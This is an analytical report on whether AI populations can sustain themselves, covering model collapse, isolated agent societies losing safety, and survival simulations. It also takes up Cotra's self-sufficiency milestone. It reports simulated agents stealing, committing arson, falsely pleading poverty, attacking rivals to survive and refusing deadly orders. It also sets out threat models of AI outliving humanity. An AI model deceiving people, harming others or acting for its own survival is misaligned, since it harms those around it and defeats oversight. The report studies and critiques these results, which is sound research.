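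Chance works differently in Crawley and Tanaka's model because all the agents succeed or fail together. If a success adds 50% to the population, every attempt loses 10%, and the success rate is exactly 20%, the average population neither grows nor shrinks. But four failures and one success multiply a population by 0.9 four times and by 1.4 once, which leaves it 8% smaller. The average holds steady only because a few lucky populations grow very large. For a typical population to grow, the success rate has to be about 24%, which requires about 1,900 agents in the example instead of 463.

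Larger numbers also give less protection here than when agents act independently. With these figures, a population of 1,000 has about a 15% chance of failing all of its first eight attempts, which would leave it with about 430 members, below the critical size. Conversely, a group of 400 should shrink on average, but it has about a 20% chance of succeeding at its next attempt and growing to 560.

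## Testing whether models can keep learning without outside data

A population of agents can maintain its size while its members get worse at their work. Hintze's taught child, which learned only from its parent's output, knew much less than its parent. If AI systems kept training on one another's output without outside information, such losses might add up with each round. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output.

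The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They retrained a small language model, OPT-125M, on its own output, and its performance fell. Early in this collapse, a model loses rare material, and later its output becomes narrow and stops resembling the original data. Three kinds of error contribute: a finite sample misses some of the data, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version the model could represent.

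### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The first kind of error can cause a collapse by itself. Suppose we take 100 measurements from a bell curve and fit a new curve to them, using their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat.

The mean of the 100 values is the point that makes their squared distances smallest, so the values lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The fitted variance is therefore too small on average, by a factor of

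(*n* − 1)/*n* = 99/100

Expected variance falls by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left.

As the fitted curve loses variance, its centre also drifts from the true position. Each fit misplaces the centre a little, and later rounds cannot correct this because the original measurements are gone. If the true variance is 1, the expected variance of the fitted curve and the expected squared error of its centre add up to 1 after every round. After 100 rounds they are 0.37 and 0.63, so the typical error in the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations.

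Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, a common way to correct the variance, doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the corrected variance still shrinks to zero in every run, even though the average over all runs never changes. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. As in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a few runs with unusually large variance keep the average up while the variance in a typical run shrinks.

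Now suppose that ten models each draw 100 values, pool them, and all fit a curve to the same 1,000. Expected variance then falls by only 0.1% a round:

| Variance left after 100 rounds | One model, 100 samples | Ten models, 1,000 pooled samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 37% | 90% |
| Typical (median) run | 13% | 82% |
| Average of all runs, with the correction | 100% | 100% |
| Typical run, with the correction | 36% | 90% |

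The closed population loses variance a tenth as fast, but after 1,000 rounds it too is down to 37% of its original variance. It does no better than one model that draws 1,000 samples by itself. The population substitutes for a larger sample here, much as it substituted for savings when agents pooled their money.

Rare things disappear sooner than common ones. If a word is missing from one round's sample, a model that simply counts words gives it a probability of zero, and it can never come back. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurred *λ* times in the original data is still present after *k* rounds with a probability of at least

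1 − exp(−*λ*/*k*)

A word that occurred ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten rounds, but the guaranteed minimum for 100 rounds is just under 10%. A word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to last 100 rounds. If large models learn about as efficiently as these simple ones, they would take a very long time to forget anything common.

### Keeping the original data

The worked case discards the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that data usually accumulates instead. It found that when each model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data produced since, the error stays below a finite limit.

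The bell curve shows why. If every round adds 100 values and discards none, the batch added in round *i* is only one part in *i* of the whole. Its random error shifts the centre by 1/*i* as much as before, and so adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total, relative to the error of the first fit, can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same limit applies to many kinds of model. In the worked case, the curve would keep more than 98% of its expected variance however long the process went on. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved a slightly looser limit for batches of any size. Under this limit, the expected loss of variance is never more than twice the loss after the first fit.

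*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that a system can also limit the loss by discarding its old data and drawing a larger sample each round, though this takes more computing each time. For the bell curve, drawing 100 × *i*² values in round *i* keeps the total loss to about 1.6%, but round 100 then needs a million values.

A closed system can therefore preserve most of what it learned from people, and it needs no other AI system to do so. But preserving knowledge is different from learning. Adding its own output to the data doesn't bring a model any closer to the truth, so the error that remains is permanent. Turgeman and Tirer worked out exactly what would remove it. Let *r*ₜ be the share of real data in the batch added in round *t*, and *w*ₜ the share of the whole data set that the batch makes up. The fitted curve converges on the true one if and only if

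*r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + *r*₃*w*₃ + … = ∞

With batches of equal size, *w*ₜ is roughly 1/*t*. Any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A share that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* is too small. In a closed system, every *r*ₜ is zero, so the sum is zero too.

This result describes the eventual outcome, which may take many rounds to reach. If less than half of each batch is model output, the error in the centre falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, so halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds. When 90% is model output, it takes about 32 times as many. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on different mixtures of real and generated pictures, and the results agreed with the theory.

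Other researchers are less optimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model that trains on all the data accumulated so far has not collapsed if collapse means error that grows without limit, but it has if collapse means falling behind a model with the same amount of real data, which would have kept improving.

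### When the outside source is another model

For a single model, another model's output can be outside information. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) considers several companies that each start with some public and some private data. Their models publish text, which every company uses in the next round of training, so a model can learn about something that appeared only in another company's private data. The models also become more alike on the tasks they share, and the group as a whole receives nothing new, so the benefit should shrink with each exchange.

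*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines which models collapse when a group of them learn from one another. It represents the group as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A stable source is one that never changes, such as natural data or a model that nobody retrains. In the long run, a model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so does every model that learns from it, directly or through others.

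Suppose models A, B and C train only on one another's output, while D trains mostly on natural data but takes a fixed share from C. A, B and C collapse because they get no natural data. D collapses too, even if C's share is small, although it would not have collapsed without C's data. Training on other AI systems' output can therefore harm a model as well as help it.

If A also learned from one unchanging model in every round, none of the four would collapse. A closed population could supply such a model by keeping an old member unchanged, although every member would then inherit its mistakes. The proofs cover linear regression and a wider class of statistical estimates over an unlimited number of rounds, so we cannot use them to predict how quickly a language model in D's position would get worse.

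### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different language models withstands collapse better than a single one. They used OPT-125M and GPT-2, which have about 125 million parameters each, and about 800,000 tokens of text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model and then repeated three steps for ten rounds:

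1. Each copy trains on its share of the text.
2. Each copy writes continuations of passages from its original share.
3. The researchers pool and shuffle all the continuations and deal them out equally as the training text for the next round.

Every group had the same total amount of text and computing. After each round, Hodel and West measured each model's perplexity on real WikiText-2 articles that it had not trained on. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability.

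The single model did best at first, because it alone was trained on all the human text, but it then got rapidly worse. Its average performance over all the rounds so far stayed ahead for three rounds with OPT-125M and for two with GPT-2. Over the full ten rounds, groups of four had the best average for both kinds of model. The group of sixteen started badly but improved. When the researchers extended the OPT-125M experiment to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

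More models were not always better because they had to share a fixed amount of text. With sixteen models, each began with only about 50,000 tokens, too few to learn much from. What a group gains in return depends on how useful the text is to the model that receives it. Hodel and West suggest that training improves a model when the text is closer to the truth than the model already is, and damages it when the text is further away. Measuring both distances in the same way, they define

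data quality gap = distance from text to truth − distance from model to truth

where a negative gap means that the text should help. A model's own output mostly repeats what the model already contains, with some errors added. Another model's output may include something it lacks. The best number of models is then a compromise between a good start and useful exchanges later, and the exchanges matter more the longer the process runs.

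Splitting the text also gives each model less of it, which limits the damage once the text is bad enough to do harm. To separate this effect from that of diversity, Hodel and West ran further comparisons in which the amount of text per model stayed the same. Differences between the models still helped. Two models trained on different parts of WikiText-2 did better than two trained on the same part, and OPT-125M did better when its partner was GPT-2 than when it was another OPT-125M. Adding more models of the same kind did not prevent collapse.

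With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the single copy collapsed more severely, and the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single copy most but hardly changed which group size was best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on text from a few synthetic sources are more fragile than those trained on text from many.

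These groups had more outside data than the bell curve did. In every round the models continued passages that people had written, and the researchers kept whichever version of each model did best on a separate sample of real text. Both practices could have slowed the collapse, and selecting the best versions may have helped the group of sixteen to improve. The experiment is good evidence that differences between models are useful when they train on one another's output. It can't show that a diverse group would last indefinitely, since it used very small models and ran for at most twenty rounds.

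### Self-play and outside checks

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go after training only on games it played against itself. It improved because the rules of each game decided who had won, regardless of what AlphaZero had predicted. The rules also determine which moves are best, and self-play was a way to find them.

Programs that check code or proofs can play the same part. Suppose that a model produces many answers and trains only on those that a checker accepts. If the checker accepts a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, then

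odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds before checking × *a*/*b*

If 20% of a model's answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 4. A checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 19, so about 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model learns to answer with that accuracy, a second round of checking raises the figure to about 99%.

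If a checker accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, it has no effect, however many rounds the model trains. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the model worse. This is a danger when a model judges its own answers, because it is likely to approve the mistakes it tends to make. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text usually stop improving after a few attempts, and that faulty reflection can reinforce a wrong belief.

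The correction has to come from outside the model, but not necessarily from a person. A system isolated from people could keep improving at programming if it had an interpreter and a collection of tests. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, in which case the model learns to pass the tests rather than to write correct programs. Tests also only filter the programs the model writes, so they can't help with a problem it never solves.

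A closed system cannot store a checker for many useful facts. It can store the rules of chess, which never change, but hosting companies change their prices, and an agent can discover that only through contact with the outside world. That contact doesn't have to include text written by people. The OpenLife agents, for example, could have learned from their bank balance which of their products sold. Such an agent is isolated from other AI systems but still receives outside information.

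### The self-evolution trilemma

Learning to win games or write programs does not keep a system safe for people. In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argued that no society of AI agents can combine three properties, and called this the self-evolution trilemma:

- continuous self-evolution, meaning that the agents keep learning from their own interactions
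- complete isolation, meaning that they receive no human labels or other correction from outside
- constant safety, meaning that they stay aligned with human values throughout.

In this argument, the ideal standard for safety is the probability each possible text would have if the agents behaved as people wanted. The agents become less safe as their own probabilities move away from this standard. In an isolated society, each round's state depends only on the state before it, so whatever the agents know about human values must have been there at the start.

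Information theory has a rule for chains of this kind, the data-processing inequality. If *V* stands for human values and *S*ₜ for the state of the society after *t* rounds, then

*I*(*V*; *S*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*V*; *S*ₜ)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much the state reveals about the values. The same holds for photocopies. A copy of a copy cannot restore a detail that the first copy lost.

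The inequality allows the information to stay the same from one round to the next, so it doesn't show, as Wang and colleagues conclude, that the information must decline in every round. A society that kept its original safety instructions in a file and never edited them would lose no information about human values, whatever else its agents learned. The inequality is also informative only if the standard, *V*, is uncertain, because both sides are zero when *V* is fixed. Even if the information is preserved, an agent can keep the instructions and ignore them.

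#### Rare behaviour and finite samples

The claim that safety declines therefore rests on a separate argument about sampling. In each round the agents produce *N* texts and train on them. If some kind of safe behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that the sample contains no example of it is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ exp(−*Np*)

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 texts is missing from about 37% of samples of 10,000 texts. Wang and colleagues assume that if neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in a sample, training on that sample makes the behaviour less likely. Over many rounds, the agents would forget it and either become less safe or keep only a narrow range of safe responses.

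The process that removes rare words could also remove important behaviors that are rarely needed. A society of agents might go for years without anyone asking for help to make a weapon. Its training data would then contain no refusals of such requests, and the agents might lose the tendency to refuse before the first request came.

But this assumption may be wrong for language models. A model that keeps refusing one kind of harmful request may also keep refusing others, even quite different ones. The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing from the sample. In the simplest case, where a model copies the frequencies in its sample, increases in other rounds keep the behaviour's average frequency the same. The behaviour disappears in that case only because it can't return once its frequency reaches zero, and a language model rarely gives any text a probability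 of exactly zero. Common behaviour is unlikely to disappear whether or not the assumption holds. If it occurs once in 1,000 texts, a sample of 10,000 misses it less than once in 20,000 rounds.

The proof also assumes that every agent trains only on the latest sample, as in the bell curve example. It would not apply to a society that kept its original training data, or one unchanged model to learn from, even though that society would be just as isolated. Wang and colleagues do give a good reason to expect rare safe behaviour to fade when nothing protects it. But their formal conclusion is that isolated self-evolution "typically" makes safety worse, which is weaker than the impossibility they announce.

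#### Two closed systems over twenty rounds

Wang and colleagues ran two closed systems for 20 rounds each. Both used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and both trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries of their discussion in memory. Wang and colleagues also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

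After each round, the researchers tested how well the agents resisted an attack that adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. They used 50 such requests and rated how harmful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which cover topics such as health and law.

| System | Resistance to attack | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
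| Reinforcement learning | Average harm rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and more attacks succeeded | Fell steadily |
| Shared memory | Got worse more slowly | Fell more steeply |

Wang and colleagues think the memory system became less truthful faster because agents summarised one another's mistakes and passed them on. The reinforcement-learning system's results varied more from round to round.

Both systems became less safe, as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not show that isolation was the cause. Wang and colleagues describe no comparison with a system that went through the same 20 rounds and also received outside data. Further training can by itself weaken a model's safety, even when the training data is harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023. The starting score of 3.6 also shows that the attack already worked well before the agents had changed much.

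The two systems also do not meet the proof's assumption that agents learn by imitating a sample of text. The first system learned from rewards and the second from its memory. The first also followed Dr. Zero, a design for agents that search for information. Wang and colleagues do not say whether search was switched on. If it was, the agents were not isolated from outside information.

They propose several remedies. An outside checker, either a set of fixed rules or a human reviewer, could remove unsafe text before the agents train on it. Developers could also add real data from time to time, or delete unsafe material from the agents' memories. They also suggest comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and restoring an earlier version if the agents have drifted too far.

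An isolated society could do the last of these by itself, using a stored copy of the original model. It would lose whatever it had learned since that version, but it could then continue from there. Deciding how much drift to allow is difficult because distance from the original model measures every kind of change, so learning a useful new skill could set off the same alarm as becoming dangerous.

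## Observing agent populations under scarcity and in the open

The agents in Wang and colleagues' closed systems could get worse, but they could not starve. Other researchers have put agents in simulated worlds where each agent must keep finding energy or be deleted. These experiments come closest to showing a population of AI agents trying to stay alive.

### Five towns of ten agents

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the start-up Emergence AI ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The town has more than 40 locations and follows New York's weather. Its agents can read live news, search the internet and use more than 120 tools. In four of the towns, one model controlled all ten agents. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

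An agent loses energy constantly and dies when its energy runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements every few days to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. An agent can otherwise die only if the town votes to remove it.

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own summary, gives these results, counting punches, thefts and arson as crimes:

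| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | None, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | None, within seven days |

The press repeated these figures fairly accurately, though Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, rounded Grok's total to 180. The totals are less certain than they look. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, not 352, and one agent's arson count is 28 in one place and 56 in another. The paper's daily log also shows Grok agents still active on a sixth calendar date. Each figure comes from a single run, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern.

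#### How the peaceful agents died

Crime does not explain which towns survived. The Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and all lived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and all died.

Emergence AI's explanation is that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. The company does not specify which actions, but the paper's other measurements suggest that little happened in the town. The agents never voted on a proposal, and fewer than a quarter of the buildings were visited by three or more agents. If they were equally passive about grants, they would have had only their three starting credits to recharge with.

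The Grok agents could not kill one another directly, since an agent can die only from lack of energy or by a vote. Fighting may have used up their energy and credits, but at least one agent never recharged even though it held about 15 credits. It told the others that it was dying and begged for one more credit, when it needed to go home and spend the ones it had. Both extinctions look at least partly like failures to carry out a simple routine, and having nine neighbours did not prevent them.

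The Claude agents avoided crime but were not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent falsely claimed to have run out of credits, more than in any other town. These messages came from at most about six episodes, because an agent often sent the same plea to several others.

Such pleas could work because agents did share. In the Claude town, they gave away an average of 0.81 credits per agent per day. Neither account reports whether a gift ever kept an agent from dying. Such a case would be direct evidence that an agent needed others to survive. Akkil and colleagues have released their logs, so other researchers could look for one.

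#### What the instructions encouraged

The agents' instructions made living and thriving part of their ultimate goal and included the warning "YOU WILL DIE" if energy reached zero, so the agents did not have to develop a wish to survive on their own. The instructions also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, while calling violence criminal. Under its role description, the "conflict mediator" had to manufacture conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the "intel specialist" was to take what it could. These two agents had the first fight in the Grok town.

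According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time can't be the whole explanation, since the first fight broke out within hours and five Grok agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

The Claude agents committed no crimes under the same instructions, so the models do differ. But the comparison is uneven, because Claude Sonnet is a mid-range model, while the other three belong to their makers' cheaper lines, and Grok ran without step-by-step reasoning. More capable versions of the other three might have recharged.

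#### Claude agents in mixed company

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, did so, and the other, Lovely, broke no rules. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of those around it. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, because Kade's only victim was the agent that had burned Kade's home. There were also very few violations. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in the Claude town, with about a 26% chance of seeing none.

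The evidence that living with other models changed the Grok agents is much better. Their violation rate was 4.6% in the Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one, where they committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions instead of the roughly 105 expected at the higher rate. They may have adopted more peaceful norms, or their violence may have come in chains of revenge, which stop when the victim does not hit back.

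The mixed town's crime count eventually levelled off. The paper suggests the agents may have begun to restrain one another, but the company's summary explains it more simply by the deaths of seven of them. One of the seven was the Gemini agent Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira and Flora had committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown.

The three survivors are not evidence that variety helped. If each agent had fared as its model did in a town of its own, the two Claude agents and three Gemini agents would have lived and the other five would have died. That would have been two more survivors than the mixed town had, though with only one run the difference could be chance.

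None of the towns gained a member either. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a new agent called Lux and published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared. A population must replace the members it loses if it is to last, and the two intact towns had not yet needed to do so.

### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, does test replacement. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they gather food, send messages, and give energy to one another or take it. No agent can live longer than 100 time steps, so the population lasts only if its members reproduce. An agent reproduces alone by spending energy to create another agent with slightly altered personality traits. All the agents use the same open 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights never change.

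Agents can also leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts, for others to find and edit after the writer dies. Some contained maps of food or plans for sharing energy. In one run, agents left a series of notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub, as well as other notes calling for independence.

The researchers ran each version five times. Each run started with 20 agents and ended after 3,000 steps or when the last agent died. In the standard version, food was scarce and agents received a little general guidance about exploring their world. Each of the other versions in the table changed one thing, except the one with plentiful food, which also gave agents a longer memory.

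| Version | Average time the population lasted, in steps | Average notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could not read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents saw their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents saw their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

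The last row shows a trade-off between output and survival. Agents instructed to be creative wrote the most notes, but they hardly replaced themselves. Their populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than a single agent's maximum lifespan of 100 steps. Populations of the standard version lasted about 17 full lifetimes, with fairly high output.

Populations lasted longest when agents could not read one another's notes. The researchers suggest that this gave agents less to think about, and that longer memory led to poor results because it gave them more. A shared written culture was therefore not necessary for survival in this world. The agents could still exchange messages and energy, so the result doesn't show that they could survive without other agents.

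The shorter survival with plentiful food is harder to explain. The two versions with longer memory differed only in the amount and spread of food, and populations with more food lasted 419 steps instead of 755. The outcomes varied widely across only five runs, so the difference may not hold up. The model is also weak by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might well handle 20 steps of history.

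### A lone forager and a starving pair

Other agents may be even less important where food is easy to find. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs gather sugar on a grid. In the adapted version, an agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays still and 2 when it moves, gains 50 from each piece of food, and dies when it runs out of energy.

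The first experiments ran one agent at a time. Over 200 steps, a lone agent using GPT-4.1 acquired nearly 3,000 units when it received the positions of food as coordinates. That is about 15 units per step, while moving uses only 2. In the notation from the beginning of the report, *R* was roughly seven times *L*, so this agent could feed itself without any others. All the models did worse, by a factor of two to three, when they received the same information as a map drawn in text characters.

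The researchers then let agents using GPT-4o-mini reproduce, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. This growth is unsurprising because food was abundant and agents could not attack one another. It also relied on the simulator, which created a new agent whenever an existing one requested it and had 150 units to spend.

The best-known results come from a much harsher test. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had:

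| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, when told it was a game | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the reported averages fit six trials per model. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials, and its 17% one in six. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

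Masumori and Ikegami take these attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts absorbed from human writing. But the instructions told each agent that it would die without energy and that it could "attack and kill" others to get some, so the agents did not have to come up with the idea. If adding one sentence about a game really does remove most of GPT-4o's attacks, "instinct" is a strong word for the cause. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

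In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal patch of poison. Three models that always obeyed when the path was safe did so in only a third of trials when it was deadly. Three others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, obeyed every time. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

Each agent in the starving pair could benefit from the other only as an extra source of energy. The two had 40 units between them, and sharing could not increase that total. An agent could live up to twice as long as it would have alone, but only by attacking and killing the other.

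### Overfishing by agents

A group of agents can also exhaust a supply that would have lasted one agent indefinitely. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents share a resource. In one simulation, they fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit.

A full lake recovers as long as the total catch is no more than 50 tonnes a month. One agent could take all 50, but five sharing equally can take only 10 each. If each takes 15 instead, 25 tonnes remain and grow to only 50 by the next month. If the agents then try to catch 75 tonnes again, they empty the lake in the second month.

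Across the fishery and two similar simulations, populations of the best of 15 models survived less than 54% of the time. Agents did better when they could talk to one another. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at the arithmetic and the negotiation.

Testing a lone fisher would help separate those two skills. If one agent also emptied the lake, the problem would be poor planning. If it kept the lake full but five copies did not, they would have failed to coordinate, and the presence of other agents would have caused the collapse.

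### Moltbook

All these worlds are small, and their designers invented the rules. Moltbook, the social network from which Wang and colleagues took their examples, hosts a population of AI agents on the open internet. It opened in January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. A person adds an agent by giving it a set of instructions, and the agent then checks in every few hours by itself.

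Within days the site claimed about 1.5 million agents, some of which appeared to found religions and plot against humanity. In February the security company Wiz found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people owned all the agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that people could post under an agent's name.

*The Moltbook Illusion*, a 2026 study by Ning Li, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were involved. An agent that acts only when its timer wakes it posts at regular intervals, and prompts from a person break that pattern. None of the famous Moltbook episodes that Li traced began with an agent clearly acting on its own. Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, and regular timing does not rule out that a person wrote the agent's instructions beforehand. Still, people seem to have driven much of what made Moltbook look like an independent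 society.

Agents on Moltbook also faced no scarcity of the resources they needed to run. Owners paid for their agents' models and computers, as the organisers do in the AI Village, and an agent did not run out of energy when everyone ignored its posts. The number of agents rose when people registered more of them and fell when people lost interest. Moltbook is therefore useful for studying how agents influence one another, but it cannot show whether they keep one another running. It was also not the sealed society that the self-evolution trilemma describes, since people kept adding instructions and text.

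### The missing lone agent

None of these studies ran the same agent both alone and in a group, in the same world and with the same resources per agent. Without that comparison, a population's survival doesn't show that its members needed one another. For example, all ten Claude agents might also have survived the 15 days if each had been alone in its own town.

Masumori and Ikegami's foraging runs come closest to testing whether AI systems can sustain themselves alone or need others, but they did not compare the lone agents with groups. Andon Labs compared models alone and together in its vending-machine simulation, but the models in the group also had to share one set of customers.

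A proper test would need at least three arms: one agent alone, several agents running the same model, and a group that mixes that model with others. Food, space and computing budget per agent would be the same in each. The researchers would compare how often the first model's agents survive in each arm. The percentages below are invented to show how one could read the results.

| Alone | With copies | With other models | Conclusion |
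|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | It manages alone |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | It does better with others, and copies are enough |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | It does better only with different models |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | It fails without others |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | Others harm it |

A group of agents can be more likely than a lone agent to have a survivor simply because it has more members, so comparing the two directly is misleading. If a lone agent has a 20% chance of surviving, ten agents in ten separate worlds leave at least one survivor 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A group of ten would have to do better than that to show that its members helped one another.

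The experiment would also need many worlds. In four of Emergence AI's five towns, either all ten agents lived or all ten died. When agents live or die together, ten of them provide little more evidence than one. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% survival rate from an 80% rate takes about 40 independent runs per arm, whereas Akkil and colleagues report figures from one run per arm.

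Some worlds would need different rules for the test to be informative. In Emergence World, an agent earns credits only when its peers vote for it, so a lone agent would have no income unless it could vote for itself. It would probably die, but only because the designers made its income depend on other agents. Having an outside judge award the credits in every arm of the experiment would remove this dependence.

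TerraLingua would be easier to adapt, because an agent there can eat and reproduce without help. Its 20 founders share a grid of 2,500 cells, which researchers could compare with 20 separate grids of 125 cells and one founder each. Separate lines would die out more often by bad luck alone, because no agents could move in to replace them. A third arm could therefore put all 20 founders on the large grid but stop them from exchanging messages, notes or energy. If that population lasted as long as the standard one, those exchanges would not have helped the standard population last longer.

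## Working out whether machines could maintain their own hardware

None of the agents in those simulated worlds had to maintain the computers they ran on. Real chips, cables and power stations wear out, and people make the replacements. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when AI systems could do all of this work themselves.

### If every person died

Cotra imagines that every human suddenly dies. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots already in place. This is stricter than being self-sustaining, because the population also has to grow.

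The most urgent task for the AI systems would be to keep running, so robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, and eventually replace them. To run more copies, the AI systems could at first shrink their models or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once they had exhausted these improvements, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and build new data centres and power plants. Over centuries, they would also have to find new materials, deal with their pollution, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

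The test also depends on which machines exist when the people die. If people still ran the power plants and there were few robots, even a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could build more robots. Cotra thinks the gap between capable AI and automated physical work would be short. Companies would race to automate once they could, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that she expects AI to be better than the best human experts at any remote computer work by the early 2030s, and physical work to be automated perhaps a year or two later.

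Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She thinks AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, so this dependence gives people limited protection.

### Adequacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much a sector would produce if all the people in it stopped working. She calls a sector "adequate" once machines alone can produce anything. Farming does not yet meet this threshold, because yields would fall by 100% without people. They would probably also fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

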